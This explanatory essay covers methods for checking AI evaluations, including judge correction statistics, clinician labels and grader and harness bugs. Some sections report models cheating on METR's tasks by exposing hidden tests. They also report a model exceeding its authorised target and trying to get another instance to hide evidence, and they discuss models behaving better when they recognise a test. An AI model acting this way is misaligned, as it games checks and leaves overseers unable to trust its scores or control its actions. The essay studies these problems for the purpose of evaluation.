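Scores of exactly 0% or 100% are a good reason to read the raw text, especially when several models share them. So are replies that end exactly at a length limit, because natural replies vary in length.

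In Gringras's main study, a configuration error capped replies at 1,024 tokens in every condition, although the plan allowed 2,048 with a scaffold. The analysis excluded 625 empty replies, 519 of which had reached the cap. In the available logs of judged replies to dangerous and borderline requests, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's final replies had at least 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% of GPT-5.2's. Some of those replies may have been complete, and the judge may have scored the incomplete ones correctly. But anyone comparing the two models on this benchmark should first read some of the replies that stopped near the cap.

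## What a second instrument adds and how to use one

Researchers caught most of these faults by checking the same behaviour another way, either by reading the replies or by scoring them under a different rule. Psychologists have long tested their own instruments like this. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes reliability, the agreement between very similar methods of measuring a trait, from validity, which requires agreement between very different methods. Running a judge twice on the same replies tests its reliability, while comparing it with a clinician who reads the replies comes closer to testing its validity.

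In an older study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren rated one another's character. Their ratings for courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have depended more on how much the children liked each classmate than on the classmate's courtesy or honesty. The word-association test was also unreliable, which lowers its correlation with any other measure. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* extends the method by comparing estimates of the underlying traits instead of raw scores, which should reduce that problem.

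An automated judge can produce the same pattern. If one judge rates replies for harm, honesty and helpfulness and the three ratings rise and fall together, they may all depend on a single feature, such as how polished the writing is. To catch this kind of problem, Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to measure several traits with several methods and check both that measures of the same trait agree and that measures of different traits diverge.

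Agreement between two methods is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent, and Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. Suppose two judges are each wrong about 10% of replies. If their errors are independent, a verdict they agree on will be wrong 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as Hossain and colleagues found for three frontier models, a shared verdict will be wrong 6.9% of the time, so the second judge adds much less than the agreement suggests.

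### Six kinds of check

| Second instrument | Fault it can expose | What it may share with the first instrument |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another provider | Verdicts that depend on one judge's habits | The rubric, and mistakes common to language models |
| Blinded human labels | Consistent scoring errors, including those that all the judges make | The rubric, and ambiguity in the prompts |
| Another answer format | Results that depend on a list of options | The topics and wording of the items |
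| Reading the raw prompts and replies | Missing options, cut-off replies, misread answers | The expectations of the person who built the test |
| Planted cases with known answers | A scorer that misses violations or flags acceptable replies | The blind spots of whoever wrote the cases |
| An independent rebuild of the pipeline | Bugs in the harness, the parser and the settings | The benchmark's items and answer key |

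Reading the replies is the easiest check and probably the best one to start with. A random sample of 60 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one reply in 20, but only a 45% chance if the fault affects one in 100. Whoever reads them should see the exact text sent to the model and the exact text it returned, next to the recorded score.

Human labels are more independent when the labeller doesn't know which model wrote a reply or how the judge scored it. Someone who sees the judge's verdict first may accept it in doubtful cases, and the labels will then repeat some of the judge's mistakes.

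A rebuild takes a lot of work because a second team has to write its own harness and parser from the written description. Reusing the original code would carry over its bugs.

### Testing a check with known-wrong answers

The second instrument can be faulty too. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used hidden software tests to decide whether AI-written programs were correct, and first checked the tests by running them on 16 deliberately broken programs. The tests caught 15. The one they missed reordered a list that it should have left alone. The only test for this behaviour used a list that was already in order, so it could not detect the change.

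The exercise also showed that the hidden tests for one task did not cover error handling, and Gozel added the missing coverage.

Gozel then looked for the opposite fault by trying to trace each hidden test to a sentence in the task's instructions. Two of the 13 tests checked for something the instructions didn't require, and both were used in the paid experiments. Afterwards, Gozel rescored every saved program without them. This did not change the number of programs that the AI evaluator had wrongly rated highly, but on one task it lowered the average correctness score from 0.68 to 0.52 in one run and from 0.67 to 0.51 in the other, because every program had been passing the faulty list test.

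Gozel counts a hidden test as useful only if some known-wrong program passes all the visible tests and fails that one. Twelve of the 13 hidden tests met this standard. Reporting this count is sensible because a large number of tests means little if they all catch the same errors.

The same method works for safety judges. An evaluator can mix replies with known verdicts into the batch, including long refusals and harmful instructions surrounded by disclaimers. But a small set gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If Gozel's 16 programs were a random sample of possible bugs, the exact 95% interval for the share the tests catch would run from 70% to nearly 100%. They were not a random sample, and the mistakes an evaluator thinks of may be easier to catch than the ones models make.

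### Correcting the judge's rates

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), solving the misclassification formula for the true rate p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where q is the recorded rate. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

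In the earlier example, the judge's specificity was 0.98 on both models, but its sensitivity was 0.95 on A and 0.75 on B. The formula turns the recorded rates of 20.6% and 16.6% into 0.186/0.93 and 0.146/0.73, which both equal the true rate of 20%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. A judge with a specificity of 0.98 should flag at least about 2% of replies, so if it flags only 1.5%, the estimate is below zero. Ausvet's online calculator marks such results as inconsistent with the error rates the user entered. Its confidence limits assume the user knows those rates exactly, and evaluators of AI models rarely do.

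Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to estimate the error rates separately. People label a random sample of the replies that the judge has scored, and the evaluator calculates

corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled replies

A harmful reply scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, so each harmful reply that the judge missed adds 1 to the sum of differences, and each harmless reply that it flagged subtracts 1.

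Suppose the judge has scored 10,000 replies from each model and people label 400 from each. On average, B's 400 will include 80 harmful replies, of which the judge missed 20, and 6.4 harmless replies that the judge flagged as harmful. The rate from the human labels is therefore higher than the judge's by (20 − 6.4)/400, or 3.4 percentage points. Adding this difference to the judge's rate for B raises it from 16.6% to 20%.

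| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate on 10,000 replies | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| Harmful replies that the judge missed, among 400 labelled | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless replies that it flagged, among 400 labelled | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average human score minus judge score | −0.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Corrected rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Standard error | 0.90 points | 1.33 points |

These are the averages over many possible samples. For the standard error, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula

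SE = √(V_judge/N + V_gap/n)

where V_judge is the variance of the judge's scores, V_gap is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences, N is the number of replies that the judge scored and n is the number with human labels. For B this is √(0.138/10,000 + 0.065/400), or 1.33 points. Combining it with A's standard error of 0.90 gives 1.60 points for the difference between the models, and 1.96 times that is 3.1. The false gap of 4 points becomes a gap of 0, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points.

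| Method | Typical gap between A and B | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 4 points | ±1.1 |
| 400 human labels per model, without the judge | 0 | ±5.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same 400 labels | 0 | ±3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | ±3.1 |

So the correction makes the interval nearly three times as wide as the one from the judge's scores alone. If the models really differed by 4 points, the corrected comparison would detect the difference only about 70% of the time.

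Scoring more replies with the judge hardly helps, because about 88% of the remaining variance comes from the human labels. Even an unlimited number of judged replies would leave a margin of ±3.0 points. Reaching ±2 points would take about 1,230 labels per model. At three minutes a reply, labelling 400 replies per model takes 40 hours for both models together, and labelling 1,230 takes 123 hours. If people label both models' replies to the same prompts, a paired version of the calculation may require fewer labels.

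The labelled replies have to be a random sample. An evaluator who labelled only the replies the judge flagged would find the false flags but none of the missed harm. With those labels, the formula would give about 12.8% for A and 7.0% for B, widening the false gap to almost 6 points.

Estimating how often a judge misses a behaviour takes many more labels when the behaviour is rare. If a model gives harmful replies 1% of the time, 400 random replies will contain about four harmful ones. A judge that misses one harmful reply in five will then appear to miss none in 45% of samples. The evaluator can estimate sensitivity better from a separate collection of known harmful replies, then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. This works only if the judge is as accurate on that collection as on the models' own replies.

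### False-positive rates with and without the correction

Arawjo built prediction-powered versions of nine common significance tests into evalstats, a free software package, and simulated how often they produce false positives. For each test, the simulations covered 2,046 situations in which the groups were truly equal but the judge was biased or noisy, with 200 datasets per situation. When the human labels were chosen at random, the corrected tests had false-positive rates near the intended 5%. Ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores often had rates far above that.

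On ratings from 1 to 5, the ordinary tests did worst when agreement between the judge and people was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many researchers call almost perfect. The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error to obscure its bias, so the test detects the bias more easily. On yes-or-no data, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

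Arawjo showed with real data that this can happen despite careful work. Trained human raters had scored 860 essays on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from six providers then scored the essays, and an ordinary test on their average scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Agreement with people on a sample of 30 essays per topic was 0.66 (weighted kappa), which researchers usually call substantial.

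Correcting the scores with those 30 labels per topic gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of labels, and the corrected test was significant in 15 of them (5%). The uncorrected result stayed the same because it does not use the labels. The correction mainly showed how uncertain the estimated difference was, and did little to shrink it.

A correction can also uncover a real difference. In one simulated example, new instructions improved a feedback tool by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shortened its replies, and the judge gave longer replies higher scores. The judge's scores showed no improvement (−0.08 points). Correcting them with 15 human labels for each version gave an estimate of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

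Whether the judge is worth using at all depends on how closely its scores follow the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, the labels and the judge together are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels. For A and B, this formula makes 400 labels worth about 2,130 and 980. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is useful when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth the trouble below 0.2. With 30 labels, 300 judged items and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

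Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model and sets 15 as the minimum. The same labels should not be used to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge will look more accurate on those replies than on the rest. If a judge and a person agree on all 30 replies, the correction treats the judge as perfect, although they could still disagree on as many as 12% of all replies. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to each model's labels, one in each direction.

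The evidence for the package is limited because Arawjo wrote both the package and the simulations that support it. The correction can only align the judge with the human labels. If the people who supplied those labels also misread B's disclaimers as refusals, the corrected comparison will keep the part of the false gap caused by that mistake.

### A medical comparison with several instruments

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used several instruments on the same four models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only smaller model, and it replaced Google's flagship when access to it ran out. Afrasyab is a physician whose company funded the work.

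The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on American licensing exams, and then answered them again with the options in a different order. A program scored the answer letters, so these results did not depend on a judge. Accuracy on the original order was between 92% and 96%.

| Model | Right only in the original order | Right only after shuffling | Exact McNemar p | Bootstrap interval for the loss from shuffling, in points |
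|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −3 to 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 | −8 to −1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | −2 to 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −3 to 3 |

For GPT-5.5, the bootstrap interval excludes zero, but the exact test, which is safer with so few disagreements, is not significant. Afrasyab says that shuffling helped GPT-5.5, which is a stronger claim than the exact test supports. In a later run with 300 questions, the difference was only 0.7 points. The other three models passed an equivalence check with a margin of 5 points.

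Afrasyab also replaced the correct option with one saying that no other answer was right. Claude Opus 4.8 still chose a wrong answer on 18% of the questions (Wilson interval 12% to 27%), and Gemini did so on 6% (3% to 12%).

The main test used 50 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A good reply would point out the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. A confident, definitive answer counted as unsafe. In the original plan, GPT-5.5 was the only judge, although it was also one of the models being tested. Afrasyab later had all four models judge the same 200 saved replies.

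| Model | Unsafe rate with GPT-5.5 as the only judge (Wilson interval) | Unsafe rate with the three judges from other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% (2% to 16%) | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% (7% to 26%) | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% (8% to 29%) | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% (17% to 42%) | 33% |

GPT-5.5 went from second place to third, and its unsafe rate doubled. The last column uses a different set of three judges for each model, but averaging all four judges for every model gives the same order, and so does leaving out any one judge. With 50 conversations, though, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Grok could be due to chance.

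Part of GPT-5.5's advantage when judging itself came from leniency, since it also approved more of the other models' replies. Adjusting for this reduces the advantage from 16 points to about 10, which is not statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four models, however, judges favoured replies from their own provider (p = 0.04). The test compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so the lowest p-value it could give was 1 in 24, or about 0.04. The study included only one model per provider, so the results can't show whether a judge favours its provider or a familiar style of writing.

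Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab then labelled 50 of the 200 replies without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts. The judges classified between 16% and 34% of these replies as unsafe, while one clinician classified 30% as unsafe and the other 48%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient than the other. Correcting GPT-5.5's verdicts on all 200 replies with these labels would raise the overall unsafe rate from 16% to 30% or 48%, depending on the clinician.

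The human labels cover only 12 or 13 replies from each model, far too few to rank the models by safety or to show whether the judges were more lenient towards some than others.

The instrument also used unsuitable prompts. Of the 33 prompts behind the 50 labelled replies, Afrasyab found that 14 could still be answered after the deletion, and 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help, for which expressing medical uncertainty was the wrong standard. On replies to the prompts that did lack necessary clinical information, the judges were 29 points more lenient than the majority of the three human raters, compared with 21 points on all 50 replies.

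Afrasyab separates what the study fixed before data collection from what it added in response to reviewers:

| Prespecified | Post hoc |
|---|---|
| The multiple-choice conditions and the deleted-message test | The panel of four judges, with and without a model's own provider |
| GPT-5.5 as the only judge | The adjustment for general leniency |
| Wilson intervals | The McNemar tests, paired bootstrap and equivalence check |
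| The blinded human labels | The review of the prompts, and the run with 300 questions |

The change in ranking is therefore a post hoc finding from a small sample. The comparison with clinicians was planned and seems more secure, although most of its intervals and breakdowns came later.

### Two instruments that err on different replies

A second instrument can be useful even if it is less accurate than the first, as long as it makes different mistakes. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) compared a large language-model judge with a small, specially trained detector. Both assessed whether each of 720 replies flattered the user, encouraged dependence or claimed false memories. Some of the replies came from models instructed to behave in these ways.

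| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 484 | 39 |
| Detector wrong | 170 | 27 |

If the errors were independent, both instruments would be wrong on about 18 replies. Both were wrong on 27, so the errors were slightly correlated (0.097). Shin's McNemar p-value of about 10⁻²⁰ shows only that the judge was right more often.

The judge alone caught 71.6% of the 225 replies that showed the behaviour and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the others. Flagging a reply if either instrument flagged it caught 88.0% but wrongly flagged 25.3% of the others. Requiring both to flag it caught 50.7% and produced no false flags. An evaluator might use the looser rule to choose replies for people to read and the stricter one to find clear examples.

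Another automated judge supplied the labels for these figures, so "right" means agreement with that judge. The large judge may score well partly because the two make similar mistakes. Shin calls the result provisional until people have checked the labels.

### Shared errors, human disagreement and different targets

Adding another judge is a good way to check whether a result depends on one judge, but it can't replace labels from people or from a mechanical test. Sceptics can object that one language model cannot check another because both learned from similar text, and the medical study partly supports them. All four judges approved 31 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected 8 of them and the other clinician rejected 5. Arawjo's six judges came from six providers, and their average still produced a false finding.

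The two clinicians also disagreed with each other, giving the same verdict on only 74% of replies. Afrasyab suggests they may have held different but reasonable views of good practice. One doctor might want a chatbot to ask for missing facts before advising, while another might accept conditional advice with a warning. Averaging their labels would hide this difference, so it is better to report the models' scores under each standard. A ranking that holds under both standards is fairly safe. If the ranking changes, it depends on a value judgment that more data cannot settle.

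Two instruments may also measure different things, as multiple-choice and open-ended questions may. Shin scored the detector and the judge on whether a reply came from a model instructed to misbehave, as well as on whether the reply showed the behaviour. The answers can differ, since only 61% of replies from instructed models showed it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the detector was better at identifying the instructions (0.80 against 0.72) and the judge was better at identifying the behaviour (0.81 against 0.69). The judge could answer only yes or no, while the detector gave a graded score. When Shin gave both the same form of output, the detector lost its lead on the instructions, but how it compared with the judge still depended strongly on the question.

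Similarly, in Afrasyab's results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest unsafe rate when the correct option was missing and the lowest when half the message was missing, while Gemini had the reverse. Both results could be right, because choosing "none of the above" and noticing an incomplete message may be separate skills.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by describing in one sentence what they want to measure before choosing the instruments, then testing both on planted cases that fit the description. An instrument that fails on these cases is either faulty or measuring something else.

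### Reading the results

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both instruments favour the same model by a similar amount | A real difference, or an error that both instruments share | The difference, along with what the instruments have in common |
| One instrument gives both models higher scores by the same amount | That instrument is more lenient | The difference, but not either model's absolute rate |
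| The instruments agree about one model and disagree about the other | Scoring error that differs between models, or different targets | No ranking until people have labelled replies from both models |
| They disagree on many replies but the totals match | Random error, or mistakes that cancel out | The totals, but not the verdicts on individual replies |

The split by model is the most dangerous pattern for a comparison, and an evaluator who looks only at overall agreement can miss it. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each approved 72% of Gemini's replies, but GPT-5.5 approved 86% of GPT-5.5's replies and Gemini approved 64%. Each judge therefore ranked its own replies above the other's.

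The earlier test for rescored replies can reveal such a split by comparing the change in one model's score with the change in the other's. Its interval has to be narrow compared with the difference the evaluator wants to report.

### Fixing the rule beforehand

A second instrument gives the evaluator another result to choose from, and so another chance of a false alarm. The rule for combining the verdicts can matter even more. In Shin's data, the share of flagged replies is 16% if both instruments must flag a reply and 45% if either is enough, compared with 31% according to the reference labels.

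The evaluator should therefore write the rule before seeing any scores. In it, the evaluator should specify which instrument decides the main result, how many human labels to collect and how to sample them, and how large a disagreement counts as a conflict. The rule should also cover who settles a conflict, what information they may see, and what the evaluator will publish if it remains unsettled. For A and B, the developer might use the corrected rates from 400 random labels per model as the main result, and agree not to rank the models if the interval for their difference includes zero.

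Afrasyab combined the judges' verdicts in eight ways and compared each result with the clinicians' labels. When all four judges had to approve a reply, 8 replies passed that the stricter clinician had rejected, compared with 16 when two approvals were enough. But this comparison used only 50 replies and was made after the results were known, so Afrasyab rightly treats the finding as an idea to test on new data.

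A rule set in advance can still be a bad one. Afrasyab's plan had GPT-5.5 grade its own replies, and following it without further checks would have left GPT-5.5 in second place. When a plan proves flawed, the evaluator can publish the planned result next to the revised one and say when and why the method changed.

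## Independent checks on published evaluations of frontier models

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). Its existing scoring rule counted an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. Sol cheated so often that the result depended heavily on this rule, so METR also published the results under two other rules.

### One model with three time horizons

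METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean the model works for 11 hours. METR estimates the horizon by giving the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

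To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length t of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the horizon, the task length t at which P is one half, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, then h = t × P/(1 − P).

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves 60 honestly, fails 10 and cheats on 30. The middle columns of the table show the results of applying the three rules to this made-up model's attempts, and the last column gives METR's results for Sol.

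| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 60% | 12 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempt | 86% | 48 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 90% | 72 hours | Over 270 hours |

If the 100 attempts are independent, the 12-hour figure has a 95% sampling interval of about 8 to 18 hours, which excludes both of the other results. This interval and Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours both take the scores as given, so they don't account for the choice of scoring rule.

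The estimates are so far apart because, when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, a few more successes change the estimated horizon a lot, and the curve has to extend past the longest task in the suite. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because METR had no data on several informative long tasks after discarding the cheating attempts.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol would not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it would have. Discarding the attempt assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which is doubtful because a model has more to gain from cheating on a task it can't solve. Sol's honest ability on these tasks probably lies between the first and last estimates, but if METR missed some of the cheating, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

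METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on how the evaluation is set up.

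The choice of rule affects comparisons because counting cheating as success would help Sol more than a model that rarely cheats. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. Under the usual rule, Transformer puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable given how little METR could conclude from the horizon figures, but it means that the developer supplied part of the evidence for an outside evaluator's conclusion.

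### Two harnesses for the same games

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark's score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which shortens a long history by summarising it.

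| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Reasoning effort changed its score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about 3 points on the Provider Adapter, so two evaluators who each used a different harness would reach very different conclusions about the value of reasoning. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

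ARC Prize gives no confidence intervals for these scores, so it is hard to say whether the dip at low effort is chance or a real effect. But Astra's play depended on what it could remember, and sampling error in the choice of games could not explain the difference between the harnesses if both used the same games.

OpenAI had made this argument two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports no score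 for the model with only the reasoning kept, so the contribution of each setting is unknown.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. The later result from ARC Prize is better evidence, because an outside organisation ran both harnesses on games, some of which are not public, and found a larger gap with a newer model.

ARC Prize prefers to compare companies through a common interface and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. Both have a point, because a customer who will use Astra with its memory features learns more from the second harness, but letting every company supply its own features turns the test into a comparison of products.

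A common harness can also favour some companies' models over others. If one company trains its models to rely on hidden reasoning that the harness discards, and another trains its models to write good notes, the harness will penalise the first company's models more. The Astra results cannot show how large this effect is between companies, because they cover only one company's model.

The worst comparison uses a different harness for each model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that widespread coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on another harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the gap was 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the published difference came from changing Astra's harness.

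### A grader that passed an agent for doing nothing

A harness can also give wrong scores when it and the benchmark's grader each work correctly alone but not together. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) found such a fault in a study based on τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests by changing records in a database. A simulated customer talks to the agent, and a grader then compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce.

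The grader saves a fingerprint of the agent's database, then resets the records and carries out the reference solution to build the correct database for comparison. The first result it returns is right, but it never restores the agent's database. The benchmark's own software uses that first result and is unaffected. Chen's harness called the grader again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. The grader then compared that solution with itself, so an agent that said goodbye without changing any records could pass the database check.

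The provider offered no fixed model versions, so Chen could not rerun the 4,320 sessions and instead replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly. The number of sessions that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also requires certain text in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

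About three in ten of the recorded successes were therefore false. The faulty scoring detected only 247 of the 1,491 failed sessions, or about one in six. The errors affected 29 of the 30 tasks, and no successful session was recorded as a failure.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
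| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

Before the correction, DeepSeek led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.3 points, with an interval of −0.8 to 1.4, so the two agents would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. Correcting the fault put Qwen3.7-Plus ahead by 8.8 points, with an interval of 2.0 to 15.6. The corrected scores still don't show which of the two larger Qwen models is better.

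Chen was checking Chen's own harness, so this was not an independent audit, but the records and code are public and outsiders can recompute the correction. Chen recommends two low-effort checks for any grader of this kind. The first is to score the same finished session twice and confirm that the verdicts match. The second is to confirm that grading has left the database unchanged.

Chen also planted faults in the grader to test a wider set of eight checks. The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations of fault and test setting that had a visible effect. They missed one fault, in which the grader suppressed its own error messages, in three settings. Chen wrote both the faults and the checks, so the detection rate for unfamiliar faults could be much lower. The method did not work on a second benchmark because outsiders could not use its software to build the correct final state.

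τ-bench has had problems with its answer key too. Princeton researchers report in the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that wrong answers in the key made agents look overconfident, because an agent could be sure of a correct solution and still receive a failing mark. When they used only verified tasks, nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved. Chen's replay would not have found these errors, because it uses the same reference solutions.

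### When a model recognises a test

A score can mislead even when the grader and the answer key are right. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares how often Astra and Sol exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. The company based the test on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

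A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 25 cases, a split of 12 to 0 would give an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0005, although the interval for Astra's rate would still reach 14%. It is harder to tell whether Astra respects its limits in general or recognised a test and behaved well for that reason, because the two percentages fit either explanation.

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It can be treated like any other measurement artifact. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test items, misbehaves at rate r on those, and misbehaves at rate u on the items it takes for real work. The recorded rate is then

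a·r + (1 − a)·u

but an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in real use is interested in u.

Suppose models A and B both misbehave on 10% of the items they take for real and 2% of those they recognise as tests. If A recognises 80% of the items and B recognises 20%, their recorded rates will be 3.6% and 8.4%. With 1,000 items per model, this gap is about 4.5 standard errors in an unpaired test. Human labels would not remove the gap, because every verdict is already accurate. The models did behave differently in the test, but it would be a mistake to assume that they would also differ outside it.

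METR saw substantial situational awareness in Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report such reasoning alongside the results, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It describes measuring this unstated recognition as an open research problem.

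An evaluator can change the clues that make a task look like a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model misbehaves more often when the same task looks like ordinary work, the original score was probably too favourable. The evaluator has to know which clues matter, and rewriting a task may also change its difficulty.

Researchers can also check whether a model recognises an evaluation by examining its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They record activations on obvious tests and on ordinary requests, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe may detect recognition in a new evaluation even when the model's writing does not reveal it. Researchers can then weaken the activation pattern associated with recognition and run the same prompts again. If misbehaviour rises, but does not rise when they weaken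 an unrelated pattern by the same amount, recognition was probably suppressing it.

Neither result would be conclusive. The probe may have learned to detect the formal style of benchmark questions, and weakening a pattern can disrupt other parts of the model's reasoning. The method also requires access to the model's internals, but METR tested Sol through an API, which sends prompts and returns text.

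METR found it reassuring that Sol's faults were fairly easy to see. OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of misbehavior, including attempts to have another instance hide evidence. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, and METR does not think ordinary testing before release could rule this out. An improvement like Astra's is good news only if the test can still detect problems in the newer model.

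### What NIST asks evaluators to report

NIST, the American standards agency, addressed evaluation methods in two publications in early 2026. In January, it published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to request comments on AI 800-2, a draft of a voluntary guide to choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

According to the Princeton comment on the draft, NIST asks evaluators to define their objective, document the settings, look for bugs, and quantify the uncertainty from both the choice of items and the randomness of replies. NIST also asks them to qualify their claims and to consider publishing item-level results along with the totals. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

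NIST also warns in the draft that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as the prompt format, even though changes in them "may introduce random or systematic variations". It suggests sensitivity analyses, in which the evaluator varies such settings to see how much the score changes.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs and reworded prompts a basic requirement. In a study of 14 models, they ran every task five times and found that agents often handled technical failures but struggled with trivial changes in wording. They treat this sensitivity as a weakness of the agent, but it is also a source of measurement error when someone compares two models using only one wording.

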